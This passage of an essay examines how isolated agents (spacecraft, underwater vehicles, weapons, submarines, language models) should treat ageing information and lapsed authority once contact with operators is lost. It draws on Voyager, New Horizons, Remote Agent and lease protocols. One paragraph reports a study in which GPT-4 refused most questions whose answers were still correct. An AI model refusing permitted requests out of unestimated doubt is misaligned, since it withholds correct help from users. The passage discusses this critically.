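The last two formulas differ only in whether we compare the past world with the estimate the receiver had then or the one it has now. They give the same number when there are only two states, so we need a harbour with three. Suppose it is open until day 10, restricted to small craft until day 20, closed until day 32, and restricted again afterwards. The vehicle receives two notices. The first, written on day 0, lists the harbour as open and arrives on day 1. The second, written on day 15, lists it as restricted and arrives ten days late, on day 25. The vehicle believes its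 latest notice.

| Day | Harbour | Vehicle's belief | Age of information | Age of incorrect information | Age of staleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Open | Open | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | Closed | Open | 24 | 14 | 14 |
| 30 | Closed | Restricted | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| 35 | Restricted | Restricted | 20 | 0 | 0 |

On day 30 the three measures all differ. The notice is 15 days old. The vehicle has been wrong continuously for 20 days, since the harbour first stopped being open. But its current mistake began only ten days ago, when the harbour stopped being restricted. By day 35 the harbour has changed back to match the vehicle's belief, so the vehicle is right again although it has received nothing new.

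The vehicle can directly use only the age of information, which it can calculate from the date on the notice. The other two measures depend on the harbour's actual state. Operators or designers who can see both the harbour and the vehicle can use them to judge a system, and an agent can estimate their expected values from a model, as in Zanni and colleagues' method.

The choice of measure changes how a system should use limited contact. Cosandal and Ulukus divided a fixed number of checks between two sources. Minimising the age of information led to an equal split, however fast each source changed, and this gave a much higher age of staleness than the split that minimised the age of staleness. As one source changed faster, that second split gave it fewer checks, and eventually almost none.

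That makes some sense, since a very volatile fact will be out of date again soon after each check. But the measure also makes the result look better than it is. A source that moves quickly among four states soon returns to whichever one the monitor assumes, so the age of staleness stays low even if the monitor never checks and is right only a quarter of the time. Operators who care about being right at a given moment would need to measure how often the monitor is right separately.

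### Predicting how long a fact will last

A general-purpose language model has to learn from data how often different facts change. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) give the example of Alaska, whose capital is unlikely to change in twenty years but whose governor that far ahead is almost impossible to predict. They trained models on news from 2010 to 2018 and asked them about later years. Among models trained evenly across those years, uncertainty rose fastest for facts that change often, which suggests that a model can learn something about change rates from dated text.

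Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, treated predicting how long a statement will remain true as a separate task. They trained a system on the recorded lifetimes of facts in Wikidata, a public database, and on phrases from news stories, such as "a new 12 month contract". Without any hand-labelled examples, the system predicted the lifetimes of 65 per cent of changeable facts to within three years, compared with 11 per cent for a baseline that always guessed the average.

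They then used the predictions to correct question-answering systems trained on 2018 answers and tested on 2021 ones. Of the 322 test questions, 157 had new answers, and accuracy fell by about half, from 36.0 to 17.4 per cent for one system and from 37.9 to 17.1 for the other. The correction multiplies the system's confidence by the predicted chance that the fact has outlasted the three-year gap. A system that is 90 per cent sure the Burj Khalifa is the world's tallest building drops only to 85 per cent. One that is 80 per cent sure who sang the anthem at the Super Bowl drops to 8. (The paper's printed formula has the probability the wrong way round, but these worked figures are correct.)

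The measure of success was calibration error, the average gap between how confident a system is and how often it is right. It fell from 0.265 to 0.131 in the first system and from 0.433 to 0.235 in the second. The first system's result was close to the 0.116 it would have reached with perfect knowledge of which answers had changed.

Much of the improvement, however, did not depend on knowing which facts change. When Zhang and Choi lowered confidence by the same amount on every question, the errors fell to 0.180 and 0.259. By that measure, this uniform reduction accounts for more than half of the gain in one system and nearly nine tenths in the other. Rates for individual facts helped more with other tasks, such as deciding which answers to withhold. When the second system used a confidence threshold meant to give 55 per cent accuracy, it achieved 43.5 per cent with individual rates and 25.6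 per cent with the uniform reduction.

An agent can also doubt too much. In the same study, GPT-4 declined to answer 95 per cent of the questions whose answers had changed, but also 79 per cent of those whose answers had not. A model that refuses because the world might have changed, without estimating how likely that is, withholds most of the information it has that is still correct.

GPT-4 and the 2018 systems are old by current standards, but later work has kept the idea and looked for better signals. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models to predict whether a fact had changed since the cutoff. In a simulation where each method could check only 20 per cent of answers against an outside source, the classifier caught 63 per cent of the outdated facts. A baseline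 that used the facts' volatility caught 49 per cent, and one that used the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer caught 45 per cent. Random checking would catch about 20 per cent, so volatility is a useful guide by itself, though the classifier is better.

*Chronofy* (2026) applies the decay rule to a language model that retrieves dated facts and reasons from them. Each type of fact has its own exponential decay rate. If any fact used in the reasoning has decayed below a threshold, the system requests fresh data instead of answering.

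### Unknown rates, bursts and shared causes

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows λ. If the harbour's true rate were half the assumed 0.01 per day, the thirty-day figure would be 0.86 instead of 0.74, and if it were double, 0.55. The 0.74 may therefore look more exact than the evidence behind it. But an agent that ignores rates and carries on as if nothing had changed is in effect setting λ to zero, which is a worse guess than a rough estimate for any fact that is known to change.

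Agents can also borrow rates from similar things. *Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026) presents HiPer, a filter for household robots that estimates whether an object is still where the robot last saw it. HiPer bases an object's starting rate on how long similar-looking objects in its training records stayed put, rather than on a table of typical lifetimes by category, such as one to three days for a mug and ten years for a kitchen counter. It then adjusts each object's rate as the robot revisits the room, gradually giving more trust to a mug that never moves than to one that moves every second day. In 116 of 120 simulated test sequences, it predicted better than an earlier persistence filter that gives every object the same starting assumptions. Other papers set the starting point differently. *PreSIST* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text to predict how long an object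 will stay. *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* (2026) keeps several hypotheses about an object's lifetime and weighs them against each other as observations arrive.

These methods handle ignorance about ordinary objects well. They help less with a fact that has no close precedent, and the learning stops when there are no new observations.

Change also comes in bursts. Weber noted that thieves steal more cars at night, so a constant rate will be wrong at almost any hour. Suppose only storms close the harbour, and a three-day storm brings a closing rate of 0.1 per day. Over the three days this adds up to 0.3, as much as thirty days at 0.01, and leaves the same 0.74 probability that the harbour is still open. If the storm came on days 5 to 7, the constant-rate rule was too pessimistic on day 4, when nothing could yet have closed the harbour. By day 10 the true figure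 is already 0.74, but the rule still gives 0.90.

The agent can easily account for this by replacing λτ with the sum of the rates for each day, which are high in the storm season and low in summer. Finding those rates is harder. Weber (1990), in *The Myth of Domain-Independent Persistence*, proposed working from causes. For a parked car, the agent lists what could move it, such as theft, towing or a failed handbrake, estimates the chance of each in the present circumstances, and adds them up. In his example, the chance that the car stays put at each time step is close to 1, but falls to 0.8 if the driver parked illegally. Because the agent knows which causes went into the rate, it can change the rate when circumstances change. With only a single rate for "harbours", the vehicle could not take account of a storm warning it received just before it lost contact.

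Shared causes are more dangerous for an isolated agent. Suppose the vehicle knows of ten harbours, each with a 0.74 chance of having stayed open. If they close independently, the chance that all ten have closed is about 1 in 730,000, and the vehicle can set off almost certain of finding a refuge. If instead a single event, such as a war, would close all ten together, the chance is 0.26. Each harbour is equally likely to be open in both cases, but having nine alternatives helps the vehicle only when the harbours close independently.

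The effect is reversed for a plan that needs several facts to hold at once. *Chronofy* caps the confidence of an answer at that of its least reliable premise, so five premises at 0.9 each give a cap of 0.9. That cap is right if a single event would overturn all five together, but far too high if they fail independently, because the chance that all five hold is then only 0.59.

In principle, an agent can represent the common cause explicitly. Dean and Kanazawa (1989), in *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation*, used a network of linked probabilities in which one event can affect many facts. In their example of a factory foreman, an announcement that the factory will close in fifteen minutes sends many drivers away together. They suggested that the system treat a sudden drop in a survivor function as a sign that its rules are missing an event. That works for announcements that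 recur daily, but the vehicle's records are unlikely to contain enough wars for it to discover the pattern by itself.

Canh and colleagues offer a partial remedy that works even when the agent doesn't know the cause. An optional part of their filter compares how many objects have disappeared with how many it expected to lose, and multiplies every rate in the environment accordingly. Suppose the vehicle expected two of the seabed markers on its route to be missing and finds nine gone. Depending on how much weight it gives its earlier estimates, it might double all its rates, which would lower the thirty-day figure for the harbour from 0.74 to 0.55. The vehicle can thus use what it still observes to revise beliefs about places it can't see. However, missing markers are evidence about the harbour only if whatever removed them also tends to close harbours. A trawler dragging its nets across the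 survey area, for example, would remove the markers without closing the harbour.

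## Third view: fall back to a safe state and seek contact

On the third view, the vehicle should have stopped its task well before the thirtieth day. Its operators let it work alone because they expected to be able to call it back. Holders of this view argue that once a long silence has removed that ability, the permission lapses, whether or not the harbour is open. The vehicle should abandon its survey, surface somewhere ships seldom pass, and call at fixed hours until somebody answers.

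The argument is more about authority than knowledge. The commercial port has a 0.998 chance of having stayed open for thirty days, so on the second view the vehicle could safely head there. But the operators may want it to stay away for reasons unrelated to the port. They may have found a fault in its type of motor, or promised the route to another vessel. The vehicle has no change rate for such things and probably no list of them. A rule that ends the task after a fixed period without contact covers all of them without requiring an estimate of how likely each one is.

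Someone still has to decide how long a silence must last before the agent responds, what it should try first and which activities it should give up. The Voyager engineers documented these decisions in unusual detail.

### Voyager's command loss timer

Each command a Voyager receives resets its command loss timer to six weeks. According to *Voyager Approach to Maintaining Science Data Acquisition*, the setting was four weeks until October 1995 on Voyager 1 and January 1996 on Voyager 2. Matsumoto explains that the team tries to send a reset every week, but antenna time is scarce and the team usually sends the command without listening for confirmation.

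With weekly attempts, a six-week timer allows five failures in a row and a four-week timer allows three. If one attempt in five fails and the failures are independent, the chance that the next three attempts after any given reset all fail is 1 in 125, and the chance that the next five do is about 1 in 3,000. The longer setting would then make false alarms much rarer, but after a real fault the craft would wait two more weeks before responding.

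When the timer reaches zero, the onboard computer treats the silence as a fault in the craft's own equipment. It tries different combinations of redundant receiving hardware until any valid command arrives, then keeps the combination that worked. If no command arrives, the computer runs the routine three more times and then disables it permanently.

Before those attempts end, the craft begins to change its mission using the *backup mission load*, a set of stored instructions that take effect in two stages.

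| Time since the last command | What the craft does |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | Starts the first search for working receiving hardware |
| 8 weeks | Runs the first stage of the backup load, or waits until 24 hours after any temporary observing programme ends, if that is later |
| About 26½ weeks | Starts the fourth and last search |
| 29 weeks, 4 days and 3 hours | Runs the second stage of the backup load |

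The first stage cancels the manoeuvres that calibrate the magnetometer and the antenna's pointing, since engineers could no longer send any corrections based on the results. It holds the antenna's aim to within 0.05 degrees on two of the three rotation axes, to give Earth the best possible signal, and sets the normal data rate at 160 bits per second. It also turns on a pair of gyroscopes for one week each year to keep them working for emergencies.

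The second stage cuts power to the movable platform that carries the cameras and the ultraviolet and infrared instruments, and to the platform's heaters. It sets up two particle detectors for long-term use and, if the required amplifier still works, switches the transmitter to high power. It also makes the thrusters built for changing course a second backup for keeping the antenna aimed at Earth.

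By then the computer operates as if it will receive nothing more, and most of these settings either save power or make the craft's signal easier to receive on Earth. Voyager's version of the third view also keeps much of the first, because the probe goes on working. The plan's first objective is to continue returning data "for as long as the spacecraft continues to operate", so the backup load trims the baseline sequence and leaves the rest running.

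Matsumoto traces the load to 1978, when Voyager 2 lost its backup receiver. A component of the remaining receiver failed the same year, and since then it has picked up only a very narrow band of frequencies, which shifts with the receiver's temperature. One more fault before Saturn could have left the spacecraft unable to receive commands. Early versions of the load therefore included automatic observations of the planets still ahead. By 1997 Voyager 2 had its seventh version, and engineers had also put the load on Voyager 1.

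Neither Voyager spacecraft had activated its backup load by 2016, and no use has been reported since. Their long survival is therefore poor evidence that the load works, because the team always got another command through in time.

### Safe mode

A command loss timer responds to silence. Spacecraft also respond automatically to faults, most famously by entering *safe mode*. The craft stops nonessential work, keeps itself powered and warm, holds a stable attitude and waits for instructions. NASA JPL describes the purpose as giving engineers time to diagnose the problem and act. The craft therefore doesn't need to identify the fault itself, as long as it can reach a state in which waiting does little harm.

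Voyager 2 did something close to this on 25 January 2020. It was due to roll through 360 degrees to calibrate its magnetometer, but an unexplained delay left two power-hungry systems running at once, and they drew more power than the craft had. Its fault protection software switched off all five working science instruments. According to JPL's *Voyager 2 Returns to Normal Operations* (2020), engineers had turned the instruments back on by 28 January and the craft was taking data again by 5 February, though they did not report normal operations until 3 March. Sending a command and receiving the reply took about 34 hours. The shutdown meant losing some observations but probably prevented much worse, since a craft short of power may be unable to keep its fuel lines from freezing.

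Falling back to a safe state can also make contact harder. In October 2024, fault protection switched Voyager 1 to a much fainter backup radio, and its team lost the main signal. ZME Science reports that engineers searched the incoming data for the backup signal and found it on 22 October. They left the main transmitter off until they could learn what had triggered the switch. An agent that changes how it communicates in a fallback state should do so in a way its operators can predict, so they know where to listen.

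### When the fault is somewhere else

Voyager's routine treats silence as a sign of a broken receiver, but the silence in 2020 came from an antenna upgrade. Only the 70-metre dish at Canberra, Australia, can send commands to Voyager 2, and it was out of service for the work. JPL's *NASA Contacts Voyager 2 Using Upgraded Deep Space Network Dish* (2020) reports that the team sent a series of commands on 29 October, the first since mid-March.

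That gap is about 32 weeks. With a six-week timer, Voyager 2 would have searched four times for a fault it didn't have and then entered the second stage of its backup load in early October. The team had presumably set a longer timer beforehand. Arkansas Online likens the timer to a dead man's switch and reports that the October message reset it. Smaller dishes could receive the craft's data throughout, but this didn't affect the timer, which counts only commands the craft receives.

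The antenna went offline again from May 2025 to February 2026, except for short periods of service in August and December. This time the engineers also worried that the thrusters controlling Voyager 1's roll, which were clogging with residue, could stop working by the autumn. JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Revives Backup Thrusters Before Command Pause* (2025) describes how, in March, the team restored a set of roll thrusters that engineers had written off in 2004. This was risky because the thrusters could have caused a small explosion if they had fired with their heaters off. Like the New Horizons team before its hibernation, the engineers used the advance notice to improve the craft's fallback.

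When Voyager 2 turned its antenna away from Earth in July 2023, its receiver was still working. If the timer was still set to six weeks, it would have run out around 1 September, and the craft would have begun switching receiving hardware, which could not have moved the antenna. The reorientation scheduled for 15 October addressed the pointing error, and it would have happened whether or not the onboard computer had detected a loss of contact.

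On 1 August several antennas together picked up the craft's carrier signal, which was too faint to yield data but strong enough to confirm that the craft was still operating. The engineers then sent their high-power command and waited 37 hours to learn that it had worked, according to JPL. An isolated agent should combine the two designs. A response triggered by silence handles the faults its designers thought of, and a routine that periodically restores a known good condition, such as an antenna aimed at Earth, can also undo mistakes that nobody predicted.

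### Leases: permission with an end date

Computer scientists have a stricter version of the idea. A file server may let other computers keep copies of a file so that they don't have to fetch it each time. Before anyone changes the file, the server sends a request to each of those computers to give up its copy. If one of them has crashed or lost its connection, the server could wait forever for a reply.

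Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed a remedy in *Leases* (1989). A *lease* gives its holder certain rights for a limited time. While a lease on a file lasts, the server won't let anyone change the file without the holder's agreement. When the lease expires, the holder must stop using its copy unless it has renewed the lease. If the server can't reach the holder, it waits until the lease expires and then allows the change. Gray and Cheriton found that short leases performed well, partly because a crashed computer then delays the others only briefly.

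The agent and its operators have to agree on when a deadline has passed, and their clocks may differ. Suppose the operators give the underwater vehicle sole use of a channel until noon on the thirtieth day. They will then send in a dredger, whether or not they have heard from the vehicle. The vehicle's clock may gain or lose up to two seconds a day, so by then it could be wrong by a minute. If it is a minute slow, it will read 11:59 at noon, so the vehicle must be out of the channel by 11:59 on its own clock. If leaving takes two hours, it has to set off by 9:59.

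In general, a vehicle holding a lease must finish by the expiry time minus the largest possible error in its clock. If the operators' clock may also be wrong, the vehicle must subtract that error too. If the lease is for a length of time, such as thirty days, the vehicle must count from when the operators sent the lease, since they will start counting then.

A slow clock is a more serious error than a fast one. If the vehicle's clock is a minute fast, the vehicle leaves at 11:58 and wastes two minutes of its lease. If the clock is slow by more than the allowance, the vehicle may still be in the channel when the dredger arrives. Gray and Cheriton pointed out the same asymmetry for files. A fast clock at the holder's end only causes extra messages, while a slow one can lead the holder to use a copy that has since changed.

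Unlike the decay formulas, a lease removes the need to estimate the chance that the vehicle's right to the channel has lapsed. For thirty days, the only people who could give the channel away have promised not to, so λ is effectively zero by agreement. A lease works only for facts that the other party controls. A harbour master can promise not to close the harbour before Friday, but a storm could still close it.

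Voyager's timer has no such counterpart on Earth. Nobody is waiting for the craft to stop observing so they can use the same stretch of space, and an error of a few days in the countdown would do little harm. Leases matter most when two parties would collide or spoil each other's work if both thought they were in charge.

### Lost links in aircraft and weapons

Operators of uncrewed aircraft have to plan for lost contact because the aircraft share the sky with others. When the control link fails (a *lost link*), the aircraft follows a plan chosen before take-off. It may hold its course briefly in case the link returns, fly to a preset point and circle there, then return to base or land at an agreed site. Many small consumer drones fly back to where they took off. In the United States, larger aircraft can signal a lost link with transponder code 7400, so that air traffic controllers know the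 pilots can no longer control them. If the controllers also have the plan, they can clear other traffic from the route.

American rules for weapons that lose contact with their operators have changed since 2012. The directive that the Department of Defense issued that year had an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. "In the event of degraded or lost communications", they were not to choose and attack targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected. They could still attack targets that the operator had selected.

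The policy section of the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not repeat that sentence. It requires systems to complete their attacks within a time and an area that match the intentions of commanders and operators. A system that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". A weapon out of contact can't obtain input, so it must terminate the engagement. As Human Rights Watch (2023) notes, the glossary does list "communications degradation" among the possible causes in its definition of "failure".

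The current policy therefore works more like a lease than like a command loss timer. A weapon's permission to act ends when it reaches the limit of its time or area, with or without a link, and not merely because it loses the link. The protection this gives depends on how tightly commanders set those limits, and the directive gives no figures. The 2012 rule was clearer, but it covered only semi-autonomous weapons, and people dispute which weapons belong to that class. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

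The military objection to any rule triggered by silence alone is that an enemy who can jam a radio link could switch off every weapon that depends on it. An article in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are becoming more important as American forces prepare to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and that humans should exercise judgement when they authorise force, before the weapon is deployed. A limit on the weapon's operating time and area partly meets the concern about jamming, because jamming can't make the limit take effect sooner. However, whoever authorises an attack relies on the information available at that moment, and a longer time limit gives the facts more time to change.

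### Agents with nowhere safe to stop

The third view assumes that the agent has a safe state to wait in. A spacecraft coasting through empty space has one, at least while its power lasts, but an aeroplane doesn't, because it burns fuel as it circles and must eventually come down. A submarine crew on patrol can't safely surface and transmit to ask for news. Even a probe may lack a safe state for an hour or so while it fires its engine to enter orbit, and designers suppress safe mode during such manoeuvres.

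The underwater vehicle's fallback still carries risks. If it floats with its motor off in a current of half a metre per second, it drifts 43 kilometres a day, and after a week it could be 300 kilometres from where its operators expect it. If it uses the motor to hold its position, it drains the battery that powers its radio. It could rest on the seabed instead, but then it could not receive a reply.

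Defenders of this view can reply that a "safe" state is the least harmful one available. Designers need to identify that state for each stage of a task, and it may differ between stages. The vehicle might anchor in shallow water, or rest on the bottom and surface for ten minutes a day to call. This is a good answer when designers can list the stages in advance. It helps less when an agent is in a situation they did not foresee. The agent may then have to judge for itself which option does the least harm, although the rule was meant to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

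### Harm done by stopping

Other people may depend on the task. If a machine that controls a reservoir's pumps shuts down whenever it loses its network connection, a storm that brings down the cables may also cause a flood. A single fault can also stop many machines at once. If twenty survey vehicles depend on one transmitter ashore and it fails, their timers all run out and all twenty surface in the same week.

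Caution also limits what an agent can do, even when nothing goes wrong. In 2023 the Voyager 2 team began to use power that a safety mechanism had reserved to protect the instruments from voltage swings, so that the science instruments could stay on longer. Suzanne Dodd, the project manager, called this a "small risk" for a "big reward" in a JPL statement. The old spacecraft loses about 4 watts a year, so keeping the reserve can mean having to switch off an instrument.

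The best reply is to let permissions lapse separately. Voyager's backup load cancels manoeuvres that need help from Earth but continues observations that don't. The pump controller could keep running the pumps at their last safe setting but refuse to open the main sluice. Permissions for irreversible actions should lapse first. If the Shenandoah's orders to burn ships had expired in the spring of 1865 unless renewed, the crew would have had to leave the whalers alone that June, however they interpreted the newspapers. A lapse rule also has a drawback in war. Pakenham's government wanted him to keep fighting through rumours of peace, and an expiry date in his orders could have left his army idle facing an enemy that was still fighting.

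### Fallbacks that go out of date

A fallback also depends on what its designers believed about the craft and its surroundings when they wrote it, and those beliefs can become outdated. In one of several examples from Voyager's history, a routine originally responded to certain computer errors by putting the craft in an inactive state until controllers on the ground intervened. Matsumoto explains that this suited the planetary flybys, when a large team was watching closely and the signal delay was much shorter. Waiting became unsuitable once the craft was far away and a much smaller team might take weeks to respond. Engineers wrote a patch in 1995 that restarts some critical functions automatically, and connected it on both craft about ten years later. The patch worked when one of Voyager 1's processors hit such an error in 2014.

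For similar reasons, engineers had to lengthen the wait before another fallback turned the craft towards the Sun, from two days to thirty. Recovery from some faults requires gyroscopes, which the ageing power supply can no longer run on top of everything else, so engineers designed a further patch that first switches off a heater. They could make all these repairs because they still had contact. The gyroscope patch was not installed on Voyager 2 until about 2016, so the craft would have lacked it if it had stopped receiving commands a year or two earlier.

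Both the response and the trigger can fail. A timer depends on its clock, and NASA lost its Deep Impact probe in 2013 after a fault in how the probe's computer kept time.

A simple fallback has the advantage of depending on fewer beliefs than a full plan does. "Keep the antenna on Earth and save power" was good advice for Voyager in 1978 and still is. Details such as how long to wait, which equipment to switch off and how much power will be available go out of date sooner. Operators can reduce this problem by revising the fallback whenever they revise the main plan, as the Voyager team did, and by rehearsing it before a planned silence. Once contact ends, the vehicle has only the last version it received, and its rule for handling old information gets older along with the rest.

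## Fourth view: act on delegated judgement

Holders of the fourth view think operators can avoid much of this trouble by giving fewer detailed instructions. Plans and fallbacks go out of date, but the reasons for sending the agent out usually last longer. Before a silence begins, the operators should explain what they want to achieve and what the agent must never do, then let it choose its own actions, because it will be able to sense things they can't.

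For the underwater vehicle, "go to the harbour" might become "bring the survey data to any harbour where a crew can collect it by the end of June, stay out of shipping lanes at night, and keep a fifth of the battery in reserve". If the vehicle's sonar detects a barrier across the entrance, it can try the next harbour along the coast without asking anyone. Under the first view it would have no instruction for this, and under the third it would already be waiting offshore for a reply.

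### Moments that cannot wait

In July 2016 NASA's Juno probe had to fire its main engine for 35 minutes so that Jupiter's gravity could capture it. JPL's *NASA's Juno Spacecraft to Kick Into Planned Autopilot* quotes the mission manager, Ed Hirst, describing the craft as "on autopilot" once the sequence had started. It had to operate without help from Earth because its signals took 48 minutes to arrive, according to Lakdawalla's (2016) timeline, so the burn would be over before the engineers learned that it had begun. If the engine had cut out early and Juno had entered safe mode to wait for advice, it would probably have flown past the planet. Spaceflight101's *Juno reaches Jupiter's Doorstep, ready for Make-or-Break Orbit Insertion Burn* explains that the designers had therefore programmed it to reboot after a radiation fault and restart the engine within 500 seconds.

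Engineers call a set of commands like this a *critical sequence*. According to Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, the fault software on JPL's spacecraft must make sure that a critical event happens on time, and the craft's own safety has lower priority until the event is over. If a fault response interrupts an ordinary sequence, the craft drops the sequence and waits for its operators, but it resumes a critical sequence once the response is finished.

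The usual caution can set a mission back at such a moment. In December 1998 NASA's NEAR probe began a burn to match speed with the asteroid Eros, and its software shut the engine down almost at once. According to *The NEAR Rendezvous*, the normal jolt of ignition exceeded a safety limit that engineers had set too low, and a command missing from the script for aborted burns then caused the craft to lose its orientation. NEAR survived, but it entered orbit around Eros about a year late, in February 2000.

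### New Horizons at Pluto

New Horizons could fly past Pluto only once, on 14 July 2015, and a radio signal took about nine hours to make the round trip. The craft could not navigate for itself. To aim its cameras, it needed a prediction of its arrival time accurate to 100 seconds, in which it would travel nearly 1,400 kilometres. But Holdridge, Guo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Encounter Design, Planning, and Navigation* that the team could not predict the time that well until three or four days before arrival. The craft therefore had to accept late corrections to this prediction and then carry out the flyby without help.

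Rogers and Flanigan, in *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution*, describe most of the plan:

1. Before the encounter, operators store the complete nine-day command sequence in permanent memory on both of the main onboard computers, so that a reset cannot erase it.
2. Seven days before closest approach, they command the craft into a special encounter mode.
3. Until two days before closest approach, they can send new estimates of where the craft and its targets will be, and a single number that moves the whole schedule earlier or later.
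4. If a fault occurs, the onboard software deals with it, for example by restarting a computer or switching to a spare part, and the observations continue.
5. Two days after closest approach, the sequence ends encounter mode, and the craft may again enter safe mode if it needs to.

*The New Horizons Spacecraft* (Hersman, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a timer that limits how long the craft can stay in encounter mode, which puts observations ahead of safety. If the command to leave that mode doesn't run, the craft leaves it after a preset time and goes into safe mode.

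The planners also assumed that some observations would fail. A computer needed about seven minutes to restart and rejoin the schedule, according to The Planetary Society's *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, so the planners spaced the critical observations to allow time for a restart. They scheduled several attempts at nearly everything the mission had to achieve, at different times and with more than one instrument.

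On 4 July, ten days before the flyby and three days before encounter mode, New Horizons entered safe mode. NASA traced the cause to a timing flaw in the commands for a flyby preparation. The team dropped all the observations planned before the main sequence and concentrated on loading that sequence onto the spacecraft. Normal science operations were due to resume on 7 July. In encounter mode, the spacecraft would have tried to recover by itself and carry on, because by then a three-day pause could have defeated the mission's purpose.

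In rehearsals in 2012 and 2013, the engineers had deliberately left safe mode available. The craft was making many of the turns planned for Pluto, but the flyby was still years away, so after a serious fault it made more sense to stop and repeat the rehearsal another year.

New Horizons exercised very little judgement here. People had decided what mattered and written some 170 rules for responding to faults. The craft could choose only how to keep the existing sequence going.

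### Remote Agent: goals instead of steps

For parts of one week in May 1999, the operators of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe for testing new technology, handed control to an artificial intelligence program called Remote Agent. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) gave the reason in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*: "The operators do not know the exact conditions on the spacecraft". The operators therefore told the program what to achieve in a given period and let it work out the steps.

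*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists only two goals for the program, which were to spend an hour a day working out the craft's orbit and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. A planner turned these goals into tasks. Working out the orbit required pictures of asteroids, so the craft had to turn to point its camera at them. A complete plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute. A second component, the executive, broke each task into commands and sent them to the ordinary flight software.

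A third component, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. It used a model of how each part of the craft behaved to predict what the sensors should read after every command. If the readings differed, it searched for the most likely set of failures that would explain them and suggested the simplest repair, such as repeating the command or resetting a device. When no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the craft into a standby state and had the planner make a new plan that used only what still worked.

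The team tested this with simulated faults that looked real to the program. In one, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. The plan failed because it required the camera to be off, so Remote Agent produced another plan that left the camera on. Remote Agent also distinguished a failed sensor from a failed device, and switched to other thrusters when one appeared stuck, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999).

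A real fault appeared on 18 May, less than a day after the program took control. Remote Agent should have turned the ion engine off, but didn't. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that two parts of the executive were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. This required events to occur in a very unlikely order, and it had not happened in over 300 hours of tests on JPL's flight system testbed. A mathematical check of another part of the code had found the same kind of error two years earlier.

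The operators gathered data and stopped the experiment, which had by then met about 70 per cent of its objectives. They wrote a fix but decided not to send it, because they had not tested it enough and thought the fault was unlikely to recur. A new six-hour test on 21 May met the remaining objectives.

That second test had a smaller problem that matters more for isolated agents, because it shows that an agent relying on its own sensors can still have outdated information about itself. A reading about the engine got lost on its way to Remote Agent and was not sent again, so the program continued with wrong information about its own spacecraft. The error did no harm, and repeating the reading regularly would have corrected it.

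The experiment is good evidence that a program can turn goals into workable plans and adapt them to faults, but it lasted only a few days and engineers were watching, so it is weak evidence about long isolation. Either ground controllers or the onboard fault protection could shut Remote Agent off with a single command. If the craft had been out of contact, it would have had only the onboard protection, and the engine might have run well past its 12 hours.

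### Commander's intent

Armies and navies have long delegated in a similar way. Before the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, Admiral Nelson expected smoke to hide his signal flags. He wrote to his captains that if they couldn't see or understand his signals, none of them could go far wrong by putting his ship alongside an enemy's.

Modern armies call the idea *commander's intent*. A commander gives orders but also describes the purpose of the operation and the situation that should exist when it ends. Subordinates who lose contact, or find that the orders no longer fit, ask what the commander would want now if he could see what they see. Suppose a captain has orders to hold a bridge so that the enemy can't cross a river, and the enemy starts wading across two miles upstream. Under this view, the captain takes his company to the ford because he knows the purpose of his orders is to stop the crossing,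 whereas under the first view he would stay at the bridge.

He can do this only if he understands the commander well enough to fill in what the orders leave out. Nelson had discussed his plan with his captains in person, and they shared years of naval training. They knew without being told that he wouldn't want them to attack a hospital ship. Operators can't assume that a machine shares this background, so they have to test for it or write more of it down.

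### Letters of last resort

Britain delegates judgement to the commanders of its four nuclear-armed submarines. Each new prime minister writes them letters by hand. The letters stay in safes aboard, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. A commander may open one only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and killed the people who could give him orders.

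The government acknowledges that the letters exist but keeps their contents secret. Former officials and journalists have described four choices open to the prime minister: order retaliation, forbid it, put the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States or Australia, or leave the decision to the commander. Only the last delegates the whole decision, because in the other three the prime minister has already decided what should happen and the commander judges only whether the condition has come true.

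The government has not published the procedure he would use to reach that judgement. The historian Peter Hennessy reported in *The Secret State* that one of several checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. This is only a report, but the test is plausible because an accident would be unlikely to keep a national station off the air for long.

Checking several signals helps the crew work out why one is missing. If the crew hears neither the navy nor the BBC, Britain may have been destroyed or the submarine's aerial may have failed. Hearing a French station clearly would make aerial failure much less likely.

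### B-59: "maybe the war has already started"

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The United States had told Moscow what these signals meant, but the Soviet officers later said the explanation never reached them. The boat carried one nuclear torpedo. Its batteries were nearly flat, the air inside was foul and extremely hot, and the crew had been out of contact with Moscow for some time.

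The most famous account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team aboard and published his recollections in 2002. According to Orlov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted that war might already have started above them and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky calmed down after speaking to the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and to Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, who happened to be travelling on B-59, and the submarine surfaced. Popular retellings add that all three men had to approve a launch and that Arkhipov alone refused.

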